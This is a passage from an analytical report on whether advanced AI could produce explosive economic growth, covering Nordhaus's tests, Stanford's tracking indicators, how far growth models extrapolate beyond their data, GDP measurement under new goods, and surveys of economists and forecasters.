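A more serious limitation is that the model has a constant elasticity, so information capital replaces people gradually. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, capital's share need not rise at all until AI workers are cheap enough to build, and then it changes quickly. The negative results are therefore good evidence that computers up to 2015 were not leading to explosive growth, but much weaker evidence about AI that can do every job. Nordhaus himself thinks productivity growth would probably accelerate greatly if computers could do anything people can.

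#### The tests in 2026

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates the tests every month. In July 2026, it rated six of its 12 indicators as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence. The indicators for growth in output, total factor productivity and labour productivity were all neutral. The two strong indicators were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. The lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation.

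An indicator counts as mild evidence if it is above the 80th percentile of simulated values and as strong evidence if it is above the 95th. By chance alone, two or three of the 12 would probably be above the 80th percentile (own arithmetic). Six are, but several of the indicators measure similar things. The simulations also hold each indicator's trend flat from 2010, so an indicator can count as strong evidence just by continuing to rise as it did before, as both of the strong indicators did.

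The lab keeps only three of Nordhaus's six tests. It drops the ratio of capital to output because this ratio could eventually fall in an economy driven by capital accumulation, as each unit of capital produces more. This happens in Erdil and Besiroglu's base case, where the value of capital falls from 3.5 times yearly output to about 0.7 times (own arithmetic). Nordhaus's ratio is not identical to theirs, because he measures capital in quality-adjusted quantities, but his negative result on this test is not clear evidence against explosive growth.

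### How far outside the data?

The table compares the conditions under which the main parameters were estimated with those in an explosive economy. Figures not given in earlier sections are this report's own calculations.

| Quantity | Range in the data | In an explosive economy | What might change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of world output | about 3% a year since 1900 | 30% | construction delays and the cost of building quickly |
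| American research effort | a 23-fold rise over seventy years | a 23-fold rise every 12 years | returns to research |
| Machines per worker | about $390,000 in the US in 2019 | $6,400 in the constant-returns base case | elasticity between capital and labour |
| Share of tasks automated | 33% to 81% in US business since 1950 | up to 100% | elasticity between tasks and how hard the last ones are to automate |

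For research, the problem is mainly speed. The Foundation for American Innovation quotes an estimate that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. If research receives a fixed share of output, 30% annual growth would double research effort every 2.6 years. Nobody has measured r under those conditions, and its value is already uncertain for human research.

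Capital per person would rise almost fourteenfold in a decade of 30% annual growth, while machines per worker, counting AIs as workers, would fall to one-sixtieth of today's American level. Some poor countries probably have as little equipment per worker, but they don't combine it with the most advanced technology.

Two models that fit the same data can differ greatly this far outside the observed range. Suppose one production function has an elasticity of substitution of 1 between capital and labour, another has 0.7, and both reproduce the American economy of 2019. Doubling machines per worker raises output per worker by 23% in the first and 21% in the second, a difference that measurement errors could easily hide. Cutting machines per worker to a sixtieth reduces output per worker to 29% of its 2019 level in the first and 13% in the second (own arithmetic).

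Task automation raises a similar difficulty, because the largest gains come from levels of automation that nobody has observed. With an elasticity of 0.3, the rise in automation from 33% to 81% multiplies output by about six if workers move freely to the remaining tasks. Going from 81% to 99% multiplies it by another 67 (own arithmetic). A small error in a parameter estimated from the first step can therefore produce a very large error in the second.

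### Why agreement between models is weak confirmation

Many growth models predict explosive growth from AI, but they share their most important assumption, that AI can replace people. Erdil and Besiroglu treat the models' agreement as a sign of robustness, yet they also write that all three of their arguments rely on a rapid expansion of the labour force, including AI workers. Trammell and Korinek likewise review what would follow from automating essentially all work, so their findings can't confirm that such automation will happen.

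Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will become a full substitute for labour, and that explosive growth is impossible otherwise. The probability of explosive growth is then at most 50%, even if twenty models that assume full substitution predict it. Additional models of this kind can only strengthen the conclusion that full substitution would lead to explosive growth.

Even that conclusion has less independent support than the number of models suggests. Erdil and Besiroglu, Jones and Tonetti, and Anthropic's scenarios all use returns to research of about one third. Davidson acknowledges that the historical argument and the argument from modern growth models both depend on increasing returns to accumulable inputs. If those returns are not increasing, both arguments are weaker.

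Models without full substitution are a better test of the assumption, and their results vary much more than those of models with full substitution, which make the strongest assumptions. They range from eventual growth of 0.5% a year in Jones and Tonetti's model, if people keep 3% of tasks for ever, to growth of 15% in 2030 in Anthropic's extreme scenario.

### When production soars and GDP doesn't

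Even if production did explode, real GDP might not. Statisticians calculate real GDP growth by multiplying the growth in the quantity of each good by that good's share of total spending and adding the results. If production of a good doubles but people spend only 1% of their money on it, GDP grows by about 1%.

This matters because prices usually fall sharply when production grows very fast. Suppose that half of all spending initially goes on goods whose production doubles every year and the other half on things whose production grows by 3% a year. If the elasticity of substitution between the two groups is 0.5, people spend a shrinking share of their money on the first group as it gets cheaper. GDP growth starts at more than 40% a year but falls to about 18% after two years and 5% after five, even though production of the first group has by then risen 32-fold (own calculation).

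In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) argues that new goods could weaken the link further. In one of his examples, the economy produces only food, which grows by 5% a year. Somebody then invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1% a year. People are better off, since they have as much food as before and music as well. But as food becomes abundant, they spend a growing share of their money on music, and GDP growth falls towards 1%.

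The same could happen repeatedly. Trammell compares this to books. Anyone can read the *Canterbury Tales* online for free, so the supply of old stories is already practically unlimited, but people spend their money on new books. Every good could eventually become free in this way while GDP growth remained modest.

*The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell, 2025) applies the idea to AI. In its example, an economy with one good grows by 2% a year until full automation arrives and makes a second good possible. Productivity in both then rises by 30% a year for 14 years. After that, production of the first good grows by 100% a year, but the second good stops improving. Because the first good accounts for only one sixty-seventh of spending, GDP grows by 1.5% a year.

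In that example, GDP still grows explosively for the first 14 years. The example shows that explosive growth in production can continue after measured growth has ended, but not that full automation would leave GDP growth unchanged throughout. Trammell says that an economy with a steady supply of new goods could also avoid the initial burst.

A reader, Jess Riedel, replies that the result comes mainly from what people want. Riedel argues that a sudden rise in productivity has the same effect whether or not AI causes it, so there is little reason to expect GDP to behave differently than before. If some people have desires that are hard to satisfy, such as exploring space, their spending could keep GDP growing quickly. Trammell himself does not consider new goods a very strong reason to expect slow growth, and thinks sufficiently advanced AI would more likely than not raise world growth above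 10% a year.

Better statistics, which Erdil and Besiroglu's definition allows for, would not solve this problem because, as Trammell points out, they correct errors in the index but do not change how it weights goods. Valuing everything at old prices would not work either. Riedel notes that a transistor cost about $1,000 in 1949, and at that price today's chip production would be worth vastly more than everything else in the economy.

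Ordinary errors in measuring GDP are too small to hide growth of 30%. A study listed on Epoch AI's page of Phil Trammell's publications estimates that official figures understate American GDP growth by 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income that Nvidia generates in the country. The gap could reach two points by 2028, which would be a large error for today's economy.

The weighting problem affects Erdil and Besiroglu's claim more than it affects predictions of rapid technological change. Most of the models in their paper have a single output, so they can't show whether people would shift their spending towards things that remain scarce.

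### What forecasters expect

In their introduction, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They also give about even odds of explosive growth if the necessary AI arrives. These estimates agree only if such AI is almost certain to arrive. If it had an 80% chance of arriving, for example, the overall chance would be 40% (own arithmetic).

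They warn against high confidence in either direction, partly because the forecast requires "extrapolating economic models beyond their empirically validated domains". They report that Davidson tentatively puts the probability of explosive growth at 30%, also on the condition that sufficiently advanced AI is developed.

Economists have been much more sceptical. In a survey that Davidson discusses, every expert thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. However, the survey did not mention advanced AI or the long acceleration before 1900, and the participants rated their own expertise at about six out of ten.

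For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. In a survey that took about eight hours to complete, participants predicted American GDP growth both overall and in scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030.

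In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can do years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. AI is also as cheap and reliable as people are today, though companies may not yet have adopted it. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average, and superforecasters gave it 12.6%.

| Group | Growth in 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid progress | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid progress | Range for 2045–2049, rapid progress |
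|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

The forecasts are medians, and the range runs from the median 10th percentile to the median 90th percentile. Even the top of the AI experts' range is less than a third of the threshold for explosive growth.

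These forecasts are hard to reconcile with the constant-returns model. Growth in that model is slow while AI workers cost only slightly less than people, but the forecasts for 2045–2049 are for at least 15 years after AI reaches that stage. If hardware prices kept halving every 2.5 years, the price of an AI worker would fall from $900,000 to about $8,000 by 2047, and growth in the model would be about 46% before depreciation (own arithmetic).

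In their written explanations for expecting so much less, the economists most often mention slow adoption, pointing out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mention ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. The constant-returns model leaves out most of these obstacles. On the other hand, earlier technologies needed people to operate them and reorganise work around them, and AI that surpassed people at most tasks could do much of that itself.

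Disagreement about how fast AI will improve explains little of the spread in the forecasts. Differences between scenarios account for 5.2% of the variance, according to a post quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). Karger and colleagues conclude that experts mainly disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. More evidence about AI's abilities may therefore not settle the argument over growth.

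Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts for their survey, but only 147 completed it. They reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region, and the results changed little, but people who agree to spend eight hours on a survey about AI may still differ from those who decline. The forecasts cover only the United States.

The survey provides only indirect evidence about explosive growth. Participants gave their 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, so someone could believe 30% growth had a 5% chance without any of their answers showing it. When Karger and colleagues pooled the forecasts, they also capped growth at 10% to stop extreme answers from dominating the variance, although some experts had predicted much more.
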